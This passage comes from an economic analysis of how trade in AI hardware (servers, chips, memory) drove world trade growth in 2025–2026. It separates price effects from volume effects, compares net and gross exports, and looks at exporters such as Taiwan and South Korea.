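The second row combines chips shipped on their own with network equipment, chip-making machines, raw silicon and other products. Chips account for only part of its 29%, since de Soyres and colleagues found that chip-making equipment supplied much of the growth in the WTO's category.

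Chips also account for part of the first row, because a server's price includes the chips inside it. The table divides products by the form in which exporters ship them, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from the cost of chips in all forms. Calculating that would require knowing what share of each server's price went to the companies that made its processors and memory.

### What made up the rest

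More than half of the growth in goods trade in 2025 came from products outside the WTO's group of AI products. Services also added to the growth in total trade, with exports rising 8% to $9.56 trillion, according to the WTO.

| Part of trade | Increase in 2025 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabling goods | $0.75 trillion | 31% |
| Other goods | $0.97 trillion | 40% |
| Services | $0.71 trillion | 29% |
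| **Goods and services** | **$2.43 trillion** | **100%** |

The WTO's own total for goods and services is lower, at $34.65 trillion in 2025, because it follows balance-of-payments rules, which count goods when they change owners instead of when they cross a border. That total rose by about $2.27 trillion, and the growth in trade in AI-enabling goods was equal to 33% of the increase. On either basis, the AI-enabling share of trade growth falls from 42% for goods alone to roughly a third when services are included.

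Services contributed even more to trade growth in 2024. According to the WTO, trade volume grew 2.7% for goods and 7.8% for services that year. The World Bank puts services at roughly a quarter of total trade, so goods and services each contributed about 2 percentage points to total growth of about 4%. Travel was still recovering from the pandemic and grew 11.7% in 2024, then 5.2% in 2025. Transport services hardly grew in 2025.

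North American importers bought large amounts of gold and pharmaceuticals in the first quarter of 2025, ahead of expected tariffs. These purchases raised total growth and so reduced AI hardware's share of it. For illustration, removing $100 billion of these purchases from the 2025 increase would raise the AI group's share of growth in goods trade from 44% to 46%.

The remaining growth was uneven. McKinsey found that trade in medical devices, pharmaceuticals and electronics grew faster than trade overall in 2025, while car trade was flat and energy trade fell. UNCTAD reported only modest gains in textiles, basic consumer goods and some intermediate inputs through early 2026. Trade between developing countries grew 8% in value in the first half of 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg, though that total includes AI hardware.

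Energy and cars are large parts of world trade, so weak trade in them made AI hardware's share of growth larger than it would have been in a year of rising oil prices. AI hardware's share was also larger in 2024 because trade in almost every product outside the AI group grew slowly.

### Faster growth in 2026

The AI boom in trade became stronger after the period that the 8.3% covers. Keaten reports that WTO economists had expected growth in AI-enabling goods to moderate after a strong 2025 as the market became saturated. In March 2026 they estimated that continued strong growth in these goods would add 0.5 percentage points to their forecast of 1.9% growth in the volume of goods trade. That forecast already assumed some growth in AI-enabling goods, so the 0.5 points are not an estimate of the group's whole contribution.

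Trade in AI-enabling goods grew 67% in the first half of 2026. It contributed 47% of the growth in the value of goods trade, according to Reuters, or about 7.05 percentage points. UNCTAD estimated the contribution at 6.8 points for the same months, compared with 0.2 points ten years earlier, according to 潘.

The two estimates are consistent, allowing for rounding. The WTO's 47% could be rounded from anything between 46.5% and 47.5%, and its 15% growth in goods trade from anything between 14.5% and 15.5%. AI hardware's contribution based on the WTO's figures is therefore between 6.7 and 7.4 percentage points, a range that includes UNCTAD's 6.8.

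The WTO's figures imply that AI hardware started at about 10.5% of goods trade. UNCTAD's contribution of 6.8 points implies 10.1% if its group of goods also grew 67% (6.8 ÷ 0.67), but 潘 gives no growth rate for that group. If UNCTAD used a broader group that grew 45%, the starting share would be 15%. The two contributions agree whatever the growth rate, but whether the starting shares agree depends on how similar the two lists of goods are.

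Staiger said the group made up less than 15% of goods trade, as 冯 reported, which provides another check on the group's starting share. If total trade grows from 100 to 115 and the group grows by 7.05 from 10.5, the group ends at 17.55, or 15.3% of the total, which is slightly too high. The UNCTAD figures give 14.7%. The starting share was probably closer to 10% than to 10.5%. A starting share of 8% is too low, because the group would then have contributed only 5.4 points, or 36% of the growth.

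The WTO's October growth rates also allow a comparison over time using a single list of products. The starting shares for 2024 and 2025 are estimates that assume these products made up 10.5% of goods trade throughout 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI-enabling goods | 16% | 31% | 67% |
| Estimated starting share | 7.5% | 8.6% | 10.5% |
| Contribution | 1.2 points | 2.7 points | 7.1 points |
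| Growth of goods trade | 2% | 7% | 15% |
| Share of growth | 60% | 38% | 47% |
| Growth of other goods | 0.9% | 4.7% | 8.9% |

The contribution of AI-enabling goods rose nearly sixfold, but their share of growth was lower in the first half of 2026 than in 2024. Trade in other goods also sped up, partly because the war raised energy prices. The 47% is therefore a poor measure of how much the AI boom strengthened, and on its own suggests only a small change from the 42% reported for 2025.

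Trade in AI servers grew fastest. UNCTAD figures in Das (2026), *Agricultural and traditional manufacturing trade stagnates as AI fuels global trade boom*, show that its value rose 104% in the four quarters to September 2026, which include the last three months of 2025, compared with the previous four. Trade in semiconductors rose 59% over the same period. 冯 reports 51% growth for electronic components in the first half of 2026.

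These rates allow only a rough estimate of how much of the increase came from servers. If the WTO's group had contained only servers, growing 104%, and semiconductors, growing 59%, then average growth of 67% would imply that servers made up 18% of the group's initial trade and contributed 28% of the increase. If the group had contained components growing 51% instead of semiconductors, servers would have contributed 47%. The actual group includes other products and the rates cover different periods, but a server share between a quarter and a half is consistent with the one-third calculated for early 2025.

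UNCTAD found that, outside the AI group, trade in critical minerals grew by 61%, wind-energy products by 32% and batteries by 25% over the same four quarters. Trade in chemicals, iron and steel, and textiles was broadly flat.

Services trade also kept growing, though more slowly as the war disrupted travel and transport. Its value rose 14% in the first quarter and 10% in the second (Xinhua, *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct*, 2026). Computer services exports grew 18% and then 12% (冯). Some of that growth may reflect companies renting AI computing abroad.

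UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* (2026) projects total trade of about $41 trillion in 2026, more than $5 trillion above 2025. Das reports that UNCTAD expects goods trade to rise about 18%, to more than $31 trillion, and services trade to rise nearly 8%, to about $10 trillion. Goods would supply about $4.7 trillion of the increase. Services would supply about $0.7 trillion, or about 13%, which is less than half their share of growth in 2025.

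## How much of the increase is higher prices

WTO economists attribute 42% of the growth in goods trade in 2025 to AI-enabling goods. They measure that growth in dollars, so it includes higher prices as well as larger shipments. In the October WEO, IMF economists found that net trade in AI hardware had grown much faster than world GDP, and attributed this to "price effects rather than volumes", as IANS reported. Other evidence supports this explanation strongly for 2026, but much less clearly for 2025, the last year that the 8.3% covers.

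### What the IMF measured

World net trade in a product is the sum of net exports from all the economies that export more of it than they import. IMF economists measured world net trade in AI hardware as a share of world GDP. For example, if world GDP is $100 trillion and net trade in AI hardware is $500 billion, the share is 0.5%. If GDP then grows to $105 trillion and net trade to $735 billion, the share rises to 0.7%. If net trade grows only as fast as GDP, to $525 billion, the share stays at 0.5%.

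General inflation raises both amounts, so it doesn't change the share. A price effect therefore means AI hardware prices rose faster than other prices in the economy.

IANS does not say what period the rise covers. It also quotes figures for net imports in 2025 and data centers built since 2024, so the comparison probably runs to at least 2025. If it includes early 2026, when AI hardware prices rose much faster, the finding may not describe 2023 to 2025 well.

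Price increases also raise gross trade more than net trade. In the earlier example of a server whose $20,000 of memory crosses three borders, suppose the memory doubles in price and each company passes on the extra cost. The server then costs $20,000 more, but gross trade rises by $60,000.

### Separating price from quantity

Suppose a country exports one type of memory chip.

| Year | Price per chip | Chips exported | Value |
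|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 | 100 million | $1.00 billion |
| Second | $16 | 110 million | $1.76 billion |

Exports rise by $760 million. The 10 million additional chips would have cost $100 million at the old price of $10, which is the quantity effect. The original 100 million chips cost $6 more each, which is a price effect of $600 million. The remaining $60 million is the extra $6 on each of the 10 million additional chips, and a statistician could assign it to either effect. Price accounts for 87% of the increase if the remainder counts as a price effect, and 79% if it doesn't.

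The choice matters more when price and quantity both change a lot. If both had doubled, exports would have risen by $3 billion, and price would have accounted for anything from one-third to two-thirds of the increase.

Customs codes cover many products, so a change in quantity can look like a change in price. The code for memory chips includes both ordinary memory and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), an expensive kind placed beside the processor in an AI accelerator. Suppose a country exports 90 ordinary chips at $5 and 10 HBM chips at $50, for a total of $950. The next year it exports 80 ordinary chips and 20 HBM chips at the same prices, for $1,400. The average price per chip has risen 47%, from $9.50 to $14, although neither product costs more. An economist who divides the value of exports by the number of chips would attribute the whole increase in export value to price, while one with separate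 data for each product would attribute it to volume.

### Better chips at higher prices

The same difficulty arises when a better chip replaces an older one. Suppose a country exports 1,000 GPUs at $10,000 each, and a year later exports 1,000 of a new model that sells for $15,000 and does twice as many calculations per second. Export value has risen 50%, but the change in volume depends on how much better a statistician judges the new chip to be.

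| Treatment of the new GPU | Change in price | Change in volume |
|---|---|---|
| The same product as the old one | +50% | 0% |
| Worth 1.5 old GPUs | 0% | +50% |
| Worth 2 old GPUs | −25% | +100% |

Statisticians have several ways to estimate how much of a new GPU's higher price reflects better quality. They can compare the prices of the old and new models while both are on sale. If the old GPU still costs $10,000 when the new one arrives at $15,000, buyers evidently value the new one 1.5 times as much. If sellers have already cut the old model's price to $7,500, buyers value the new one twice as much. Another method, hedonic adjustment, uses the prices of many chips to estimate what buyers pay for features such as memory and speed, then subtracts the value of the improvements from the price increase.

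Neither method fully solves the problem for AI chips. A GPU that calculates twice as fast may not train a model twice as fast, because memory or network connections can limit its speed. Statistical offices also adjust for quality in different ways, so the IMF's and WTO's figures for world trade volume combine several approaches.

Each new generation of GPUs does more work per chip, so exports of computing power can grow rapidly while the number of chips exported barely changes. The IMF's finding could therefore be correct for the number of chips but wrong for computing power.

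### Prices in 2025

AI hardware prices seem to have risen in 2025, but more slowly than quantities. The most direct estimate, that import prices for AI-related goods rose about 10% in 2025, is secondhand. *14.8% 的 AI 商品，撑起全球贸易近半增量*, an article that the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 labels as AI-generated, reports that the WTO's October outlook cites the European Central Bank (ECB) for this estimate. The article's trade figures match those in other accounts of the outlook, which is some reason to trust it, but the 10% remains provisional.

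The value of trade in AI-enabling goods rose 31% that year, according to the WTO's October figures. If prices rose 10%, volume rose about 19% (1.31 / 1.10 = 1.19). On the WTO's March figure of 21.9%, volume rose about 11%, roughly as much as prices. Neither result fits a boom driven by "price effects rather than volumes". If the ECB measured prices in euros, the price increase in dollars was probably larger, because the dollar weakened against the euro that year.

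Allianz Trade's *How AI is rewiring global trade* gives price a larger role. It attributes two-thirds of the growth in Asian semiconductor exports "over the past two years" to higher prices and one-third to higher volumes. These exports include chips for phones and cars as well as AI, so some of the price increase may have been a recovery from the weak electronics market of 2023. Semiconductor prices may also have risen faster than prices for the servers, network equipment and machines in the rest of the WTO's group.

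Detailed customs data don't necessarily show how much of the increase came from higher prices. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used them to study AI-related imports into the United States but did not separate price from volume, according to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026).

### Prices in 2026

Price increases were much larger in 2026. The ECB estimate reported by 钛媒体 puts them at 20% to 30% in the first half of the year. HSBC's *Trade without AI* reports that US AI-related imports rose 60% in value but only 8% in volume in the first five months, which implies that their average price rose about 48% (1.60 / 1.08 = 1.48). HSBC also found that the share of AI-enabling goods in US imports had nearly doubled since the start of 2025, mostly because of "soaring component prices".

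The two estimates may differ because they cover different places and products. Improvements in quality could also explain part of the gap. If HSBC's analysts measured volume by counting or weighing servers, the added cost of better chips would count as higher prices rather than more computing power.

Memory prices seem to have risen most. According to Yonhap's *Korea's chip export boom increasingly reliant on US-led supply chain* (2026), South Korea's chip exports were worth nearly 260% more in October 2026 than a year earlier. New chip factories take years to build, so output cannot have grown nearly that fast. Even if South Korea exported 30% more chips, their average price must have risen to about 2.8 times its earlier level. That figure includes any shift from ordinary memory to more expensive HBM, so it overstates the price increase for a given chip. The Bank of Korea lists falling memory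 prices among the risks to the country's exports.

Consumer prices suggest that better chips explain only part of the increase. *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026) reports the IMF's finding that rapidly rising memory costs had begun to affect core goods prices, which exclude food and energy, in some advanced economies. If memory prices had risen only because AI companies were buying better chips, manufacturers of consumer goods would have had no extra cost to pass on.

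According to the IMF, AI investment has increased demand faster than the economy can meet it. 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) reports that IMF economists found spending on semiconductors, data centers, power generation and cooling had added to demand for capital goods, construction, land, energy and skilled workers. This raises inflation now, while any broad gain in productivity from AI is still to come.

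### Value and volume in total goods trade

Prices in goods trade as a whole rose only slightly until 2026. Business Recorder's *WTO downgrades global trade growth forecast to 0.5pc* gives the WTO's value and volume figures for 2024 and the first half of 2025, and later WTO publications give the remaining figures.

| Period | Growth in value | Growth in volume | Implied change in dollar prices |
|---|---|---|---|
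| 2024 | 2% | 2.8% | −0.8% |
| First half of 2025 | 6% | 4.9% | +1.0% |
| 2025 | 7% | 4.2% | +2.7% |
| First half of 2026 | 15% | 3.5% | +11.1% |

Growth in value more than doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while growth in volume slowed. UNCTAD warned that strong growth in value was hiding weak volumes. According to 潘, its economists linked the weakness to price movements in certain sectors and expected trade in goods and services to grow about 4% at constant prices in 2026. Their December projection of about $41 trillion implies growth of roughly 15% in value, so prices would account for most of the year's increase.

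Removing price changes may increase AI hardware's share of trade growth in the first half of 2026, because the prices of other goods, especially energy, rose too. AI-enabling goods started at about 10.5% of goods trade and grew 67% in value. Their share of the 3.5% growth in trade volume depends on how much of that 67% came from higher prices.

| Assumed price increase for AI-enabling goods | Their growth in volume | Contribution to growth in goods volume | Share of growth |
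|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, the low end of the ECB estimate | 39% | 4.1 points | 117% |
| 30%, the high end of the ECB estimate | 28% | 3.0 points | 85% |
| 48%, as HSBC's US figures imply | 13% | 1.3 points | 38% |

AI hardware accounted for 47% of the increase by value. If its share by volume was above 100%, the volume of trade in all other goods fell. That is possible in a half-year when war disrupted energy and fertilizer shipments, but the range is too wide to tell.

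Higher AI hardware prices account for only part of the 11.5 percentage point gap between growth in value and growth in volume. The ECB estimates that they contributed between 3 and 4 points, while HSBC estimates nearly 6. The rest came from more expensive energy, exchange rates and the prices of other goods.

### What this means for the 8.3%

If the 8.3% measures volume, the WTO's value-based shares need adjusting for the change in AI hardware prices from 2023 to 2025 before they can be applied to it. The ECB's estimate of a rise of about 10% covers only 2025. The two-year price increase was about 10% if prices were flat in 2024, or about 20% if they also rose about 10% that year.

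The table applies both assumptions to the WTO's March and October 2026 figures for goods trade. Goods on the March list started at 13% of trade and grew 33% in value, while those on the October list started at about 7.5% and grew 52%. 钛媒体 reports that the WTO shortened its list in 2026 and that the remaining goods made up 7% to 8% of trade from 2016 to 2023, which supports the lower starting share.

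| AI hardware prices, 2023 to 2025 | Share of growth in goods volume, March list | Share of growth in goods volume, October list |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58% | 55% |
| Up 10% | 37% | 40% |
| Up 20% | 19% | 28% |

The shares in the first row are higher than the value-based shares of 48% and 43% because total goods trade grew less in volume than in value. If AI hardware prices rose by 10% or more, AI hardware's share of volume growth is lower than its share of value growth on both lists. Its plausible share of the growth in goods trade volume is therefore about a fifth to two-fifths.

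The IMF's usual volume measure also includes services, which lowers the range further. If goods were three-quarters of total trade, AI-enabling goods contributed between 1.1 and 2.1 of the 8.3 percentage points, or about 13% to 26%. These numbers rely on one secondhand price estimate for 2025 and none for 2024, so they are closer to a hypothetical calculation than a measurement.

The three growth rates that Sputnik attributed to the IMF imply a much higher share. If the 8.3% for total trade, the 29% for AI-related goods and the 4.6% for other trade all measure volume, AI-related goods supplied 45% to 53% of volume growth, with no adjustment needed. But a 29% rise in volume is difficult to reconcile with the IMF's finding that price mattered more than volume for AI-related goods. Prices would also have had to rise by more than 29%, which would have raised the value of this trade by more than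 66% in two years (1.29 × 1.29 = 1.66), while the WTO's highest estimate is 52%.

One explanation for the mismatch is that the 29% measures value, in which case the 8.3% presumably does too, and the 45% to 53% is a share of dollar value. Another is that the price finding covers a narrower group of products, or a period that includes 2026. IMF economists made that finding about computing hardware, not all AI-related goods, so the mismatch makes it less likely that the 8.3% measures volume but does not rule it out.

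BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported in July that the IMF already put growth in world trade volume at 5% for 2025, so the same rate in the October WEO was not a late revision. The mismatch between the 8.3% and the annual volume growth rates therefore remains, which adds a little more doubt.

Adjusting for quality could raise AI hardware's share of volume growth above these estimates. If statisticians counted each new GPU as several old ones, measured AI hardware prices could fall even as buyers paid more per chip. The volume of AI hardware trade would then grow faster than its value, and total trade volume would also grow faster. The range of 13% to 26% assumes that measured prices rose, so it is not an upper limit on the growth in computing power traded.

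## Which economies export the hardware

Taiwan and South Korea account for most of the world's net exports of AI hardware. China has the largest gross exports, but it imports more of this hardware than it exports.

### Gross and net exports

An economy's gross exports include goods that it imported and then resold abroad. An economy that imports $95 billion of chips and re-exports them for $100 billion has gross exports of $100 billion but net exports of $5 billion. The table shows this effect in an invented world of four economies, in billions of dollars.

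| Economy | Exports | Imports | Net exports | Share of gross exports | Share of net exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 120 | 20 | +100 | 30% | 95% |
| Port | 100 | 95 | +5 | 25% | 5% |
| Assembler | 160 | 215 | −55 | 40% | None |
| Data-center owner | 20 | 70 | −50 | 5% | None |

The last column shows each economy's net exports as a share of the $105 billion total for all net exporters. The assembler is the largest gross exporter but has no share of net exports. The chip maker's share of net exports is more than three times its share of gross exports, partly because world net trade is about a quarter of gross trade.

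Allianz Trade ranks economies by gross exports. According to The Asset, a financial magazine, it puts China first with 18% of global trade in AI-related goods. Taiwan has 12%, Hong Kong 11%, Singapore 7%, South Korea 6%, Malaysia 4% and Japan 3%. South Korea ranks below Hong Kong and Singapore, trading hubs that resell large quantities of other economies' goods, though Singapore also has its own chip factories.

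IMF economists rank exporters by net trade, which suits a report about economic growth. GDP adds exports and subtracts imports, so goods that a port imports and resells add little to GDP, even in large volumes.

### The 62% share

Taiwan and South Korea together supply 62% of net trade in "computing hardware related to AI", according to an IANS report on the October WEO. IANS doesn't give each economy's share or the year for the 62%. The matching figure for buyers is for 2025, when China and the United States accounted for more than 75% of net imports, so the 62% is probably for 2025 too.

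The 62% measures the level of trade, so the two economies may have supplied more or less than 62% of the growth in AI hardware trade since 2023. It also covers only computing hardware, though that probably includes memory.

By Allianz Trade's figures, Taiwan and South Korea together account for 18% of gross exports. Netting explains some of the gap between 18% and 62%, because it removes resales through Hong Kong and most of China's exports. The rest comes from differences between the product lists. Allianz Trade counts many goods that other economies make in large quantities, such as telecoms equipment, while the IMF's category seems to consist mainly of servers and chips, in which Taiwan and South Korea specialize.

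All other net exporters account for the remaining 38% of net trade. According to Webull's *Riding on AI boom*, the IMF in July named Thailand and Malaysia as the next two in a slightly different category, "AI-related hardware". Vietnam exports a lot of electronics but was not in the top four. Its factories import many of the parts they assemble, which lowers its net exports.

### Export growth since 2023

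Goods exports from all five Asian suppliers grew faster than world goods trade, which rose about 9% in value from 2023 to 2025. The table shows rounded totals from national trade statistics for all goods, not only AI hardware.

| Economy | Exports in 2023 | Exports in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $432 billion | $641 billion | 48% |
| Vietnam | $355 billion | $475 billion | 34% |
| Thailand | $285 billion | $340 billion | 19% |
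| Malaysia | 1.43 trillion ringgit | 1.61 trillion ringgit | 13% |
| South Korea | $632 billion | $710 billion | 12% |

Malaysia's exports grew more in dollars than in ringgit because the ringgit strengthened over the period. Taiwan's exports rose by about $209 billion, nearly a tenth of the increase in world goods trade, although Taiwan accounted for less than 2% of that trade in 2023. South Korea's rose by about $78 billion. These are gross figures, so Taiwan's increase includes the cost of the South Korean memory in its servers.

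### Taiwan: processors and servers

Taiwan exports AI hardware at several stages of production. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, including those Nvidia designs. It prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, then it or a partner packages each processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Other Taiwanese companies, such as Foxconn and Quanta, mount the packaged chips on boards and build the boards into servers, either in Taiwan or at factories abroad.

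Taiwan is a large importer of chips as well as an exporter because it packages chips made elsewhere. A growing share of South Korea's semiconductor exports goes to Taiwan for packaging, according to *South Korean chip exports increasingly flow to Taiwan for TSMC packaging* (Wang, 2026), an article in the technology newspaper DIGITIMES.

### South Korea: memory

Samsung and SK hynix, both South Korean, make most of the world's memory chips. Besides HBM, AI servers use ordinary memory (DRAM) and the flash memory in solid-state drives, which store data.

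South Korea's chip exports rose from about $99 billion in 2023 to about $173 billion in 2025. That increase of roughly $75 billion is nearly as large as the rise in the country's total exports. But 2023 was a very bad year for memory chips. Chip exports had been about $129 billion in 2022, so around two-fifths of the increase only made up for the drop in 2023.

Growth was much faster in 2026. In November, South Korea's total exports rose 100.2% from a year earlier, to $121.6 billion, and its chip exports rose 264.9%, to $63 billion, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea's AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026). Based on those rates, chips accounted for about three-quarters of the increase. All other exports grew about 35%, which would be exceptional in a normal year.

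Some of these other exports are also AI hardware. Exports of computers and accessories rose more than fivefold in October because of demand for solid-state drives for servers, according to Global Times' *South Korea's ICT exports to Chinese mainland, HK jump 213.1% in Oct* (2026). South Korean statisticians count the drives as computer accessories, not chips, though their main component is flash memory. Higher memory prices account for much of the growth in both categories.

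### Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam: assembly, testing and components

Southeast Asian factories mostly work on chips that companies elsewhere designed and printed. Malaysia has a large industry that cuts finished wafers into chips, then encases and tests them. Thailand makes hard disk drives and printed circuit boards. In Vietnam, companies assemble and test chips and build computers, phones and their components.

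World Bank economists called a surge in AI-related exports a bright spot for the region in 2025, particularly in these three countries, according to Vietnam's chamber of commerce (VCCI, 2026). By October 2026, they had found that AI-related products accounted for more than half of export growth in most East Asian and Pacific economies, and for more than 70% in Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. *世界银行上调东亚及太平洋地区增长预期至4.5% 警告AI产业集中风险* (金融界, 2026), which reports these findings, does not state the period they cover.

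These shares are high partly because growth in the region's other trade was weak or even negative, according to the World Bank.

The *ASEAN+3 Regional Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026), from the region's economic monitoring office, AMRO, puts total export growth for China, Japan, South Korea and most of Southeast Asia at 19.8% in March 2026. Goods on the WTO's AI-enabling list accounted for 62.7% of that growth, or about 12.4 percentage points. China and South Korea export far more than Malaysia or Vietnam, so this average is a poor guide to the smaller economies.

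The work these countries do is usually less profitable than designing or printing advanced chips. Among the region's developing economies, only China takes much part in the high end of the AI supply chain so far, according to World Bank economists in slides published by Development Asia (2026).

Mexico is these countries' main rival in assembling hardware. The Asset reports that Mexico's AI-related exports grew 62% in 2025, the fastest rate of any economy in Allianz Trade's count. Its net exports are much smaller because its factories import boards from Taiwan.

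### Why China is a net importer

China can be the largest gross exporter of AI-related goods and still a net importer of AI hardware because its factories buy processors and memory from Taiwan and South Korea and export finished electronics. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects East Asia and Pacific* (2026) reports this pattern in early 2026, when technology products boosted China's exports and purchases of high-tech inputs raised its imports.

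Suppose a Chinese company imports $40 of memory, puts it in a server and exports the server for $100. If the product list includes memory and servers, the company adds $60 to China's net exports of listed products. If the company instead exports the memory in a phone, and the list leaves out phones, the purchase lowers that figure by $40, even though the memory doesn't stay in China and has nothing to do with AI.

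China's net imports of AI hardware may therefore overstate how much of it Chinese data centers use. The error would be large if the IMF's product list includes all memory chips, and small if it includes only server memory and processors.

Statisticians treat Hong Kong as a separate economy, so chips that pass through it to the mainland count as Hong Kong's exports and China's imports.

### Value added and spillovers

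Even net exports do not show how much an economy earns from AI hardware, because they subtract only imports on the same product list. A server maker also buys chemicals, metals and design services from abroad. Value added subtracts all imported inputs, leaving the part of an export's price that is earned inside the economy.

The difference between gross exports and value added can be very large in Southeast Asia. AI-related exports equal 34% of GDP in Malaysia and 32% in Vietnam, according to the WBG Institute's *Episode 38. The Next Growth Model*, a World Bank Group podcast. These percentages compare gross exports with GDP, which measures value added. If Malaysian workers and companies earned a quarter of the price of those exports, AI hardware would directly contribute 8.5% of Malaysia's GDP instead of 34%.

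When one economy buys inputs from another, the supplier earns income. IMF economists call this a value-added spillover. The October WEO estimates the spillovers from South Korea's and Taiwan's technology exports, but IANS's account of it does not give their size. Economists usually calculate such spillovers by tracing inputs back through the supply chain.

Suppose Taiwan exports a server for $100,000. Its manufacturer buys $30,000 of memory from South Korea and $10,000 of materials from Japan. To make the memory, the South Korean company buys $5,000 of chemicals from Japan.

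| Economy | Sales | Bought-in inputs | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |
| South Korea | $30,000 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| Japan | $15,000 | None | $15,000 |

The three amounts of value added sum to the server's price, and $40,000 of it goes to economies other than Taiwan. Japan gains $15,000, even though it sold only $10,000 of goods directly to the server maker.

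For whole economies, economists do the same calculation with an international input-output table:

value added = **v** × (**I** − **A**)⁻¹ × **e**

Here **e** lists the exports, **A** lists what each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of output, and **v** gives each industry's value added per dollar of output. **I** is the identity matrix. The inverse equals **I** + **A** + **A**² + …, so multiplying it by **e** adds up the exports, the inputs needed to make them, the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on. In the example, these amounts are $100,000, $40,000 and $5,000.

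The method assumes that industries keep buying inputs in the same proportions, which is unrealistic when prices rise quickly. If the memory in the server doubles in price to $60,000 and the server maker passes on the increase, South Korea's value added rises by $30,000 and Japan's does not change. But a calculation based on an older input-output table would allocate a sixth of all spending on memory to Japanese chemicals, wrongly assigning $5,000 of the increase to Japan. Since the IMF attributes the rise in net AI hardware trade mainly to prices, spillovers to suppliers may be smaller than the growth in export values suggests.

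The economies most likely to gain are those that supply chip factories. Japan supplies chemicals, silicon wafers and machines, while the Netherlands and the United States supply machines. Standard input-output tables count chip-making machines as investment rather than as inputs because they last for years, so a calculation limited to inputs would miss most of the Dutch gain.

American companies also earn income that trade data can attribute to Taiwan. Nvidia pays TSMC to make a processor, then sells it at a much higher price to a company that builds servers. When a server leaves Taiwan, its customs value includes Nvidia's profit. Much of that profit is American value added, but input-output tables show this only if statisticians have recorded the profit as a payment for American design.

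Korea Pro reports that demand for equipment, steel and machinery could spread South Korea's export gains to smaller domestic firms and to regions without chip factories.

### Exports and economic growth

The clearest evidence that AI hardware exports raised growth comes from early 2026. The four largest net exporters, Taiwan, South Korea, Thailand and Malaysia, beat the IMF's first-quarter growth forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points, while the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026).

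BOFIT notes that the 4.4-point gap is annualized, so it is the gap that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year. South Korea's economy grew at an annualized rate of 7.5%, compared with an IMF forecast of 1.8%. Without annualizing, it grew about 1.8% in the quarter, compared with a forecast of a little over 0.4%. If the 4.4 points are a simple average, the other three economies beat their forecasts by about 4 points on average, so South Korea alone does not explain the result.

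A forecast error doesn't measure the effect of AI exports directly, because it also includes anything else the forecasters missed. Four economies in one quarter are also a small sample. But South Korea depends heavily on energy from the Middle East, so the war should have slowed its growth. That makes strong technology exports a more convincing explanation.

The IMF's growth forecasts for 2026 rose during the year for several of the exporters.

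| Economy | April forecast for 2026 | October forecast for 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.2% | 10.7% | +5.5 points |
| South Korea | 1.9% | 3.3% | +1.4 points |
| Vietnam | 7.1% | 8.4% | +1.3 points |
| Malaysia | 4.7% | 5.2% | +0.5 points |

The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast for Taiwan to 10.7% because of exports of AI chips and servers, according to Gómez's *Why the IMF Sees Taiwan Growing 10.7 Percent in 2026* (2026). That forecast is the highest in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Focus Taiwan's *IMF sharply raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP growth forecast to 10.7%* (2026). The IMF's July *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) credits AI hardware exports and investment with an earlier increase in South Korea's growth forecast, to 2.6%.

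The link between hardware exports and growth was weaker during the period that the 8.3% covers. Taiwan's economy grew 8.8% in 2025, but South Korea's grew only 1.1%, even though its chip exports rose by more than a fifth. A weak domestic economy can outweigh an export boom, particularly one in a single industry.

Higher chip prices help explain why South Korea's chip exports could more than triple in 2026 while the IMF expected its economy to grow by only 3.3%. These forecasts measure real GDP, which removes price changes, so selling the same number of memory chips at three times the price does not raise it. The country still becomes richer, because it can buy more imports with the income from each chip, which economists call an improvement in the terms of trade. The extra income can raise real GDP later, when companies and workers spend it.

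Thailand also shows that being a leading exporter does not guarantee fast growth. In October the World Bank raised its 2026 growth forecast for Thailand by 0.7 points, but only to 2.0%, according to International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026). The World Bank's forecast for Vietnam was 7.4%, a point below the IMF's, published a week later. That gap is a reason not to read much into small revisions.

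The October WEO treats energy as equally important. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the strongest economies combine close ties to the AI hardware supply chain with limited exposure to the energy shock. It also reports that 32 economies now supply 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April. The IMF attributes this concentration to the war as well as to AI, so the figure is not a count of AI exporters.

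### South Korea's dependence on American buyers

In November 2026 the Bank of Korea published a study of who ultimately buys South Korea's chips. Its economists found that four memory-related products, including HBM and DRAM, accounted for about 77% of the increase in the country's total exports between 2023 and the 12 months to June 2026, according to Yonhap. Half of those 12 months fall after 2025, so the 77% does not apply to 2023 to 2025 alone.

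In customs data, the buyers of Korea's AI-related exports look more varied than before. *Korea's chip exposure to US tech giants deepens* (Im, 2026) lists the destinations of these exports.

| Destination | 2023 | July 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 33.3% | 26.8% |
| Taiwan | 8.0% | 14.8% |
| United States | 9.8% | 15.8% |

Bank of Korea economists argue that the variety of destinations for South Korea's exports is misleading, because much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped to Taiwan ends up in the United States. Spending by a few large US technology companies therefore affects South Korean exports both directly and through Taiwan.

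The table shows that Taiwan and the United States together took 30.6% of AI-related exports, up from 17.8% in 2023. Even if everything sent to Taiwan continued to the United States, these two routes would carry less than a third of the total to American buyers. Showing that most of the exports depend on American buyers would therefore require evidence about chips shipped elsewhere.

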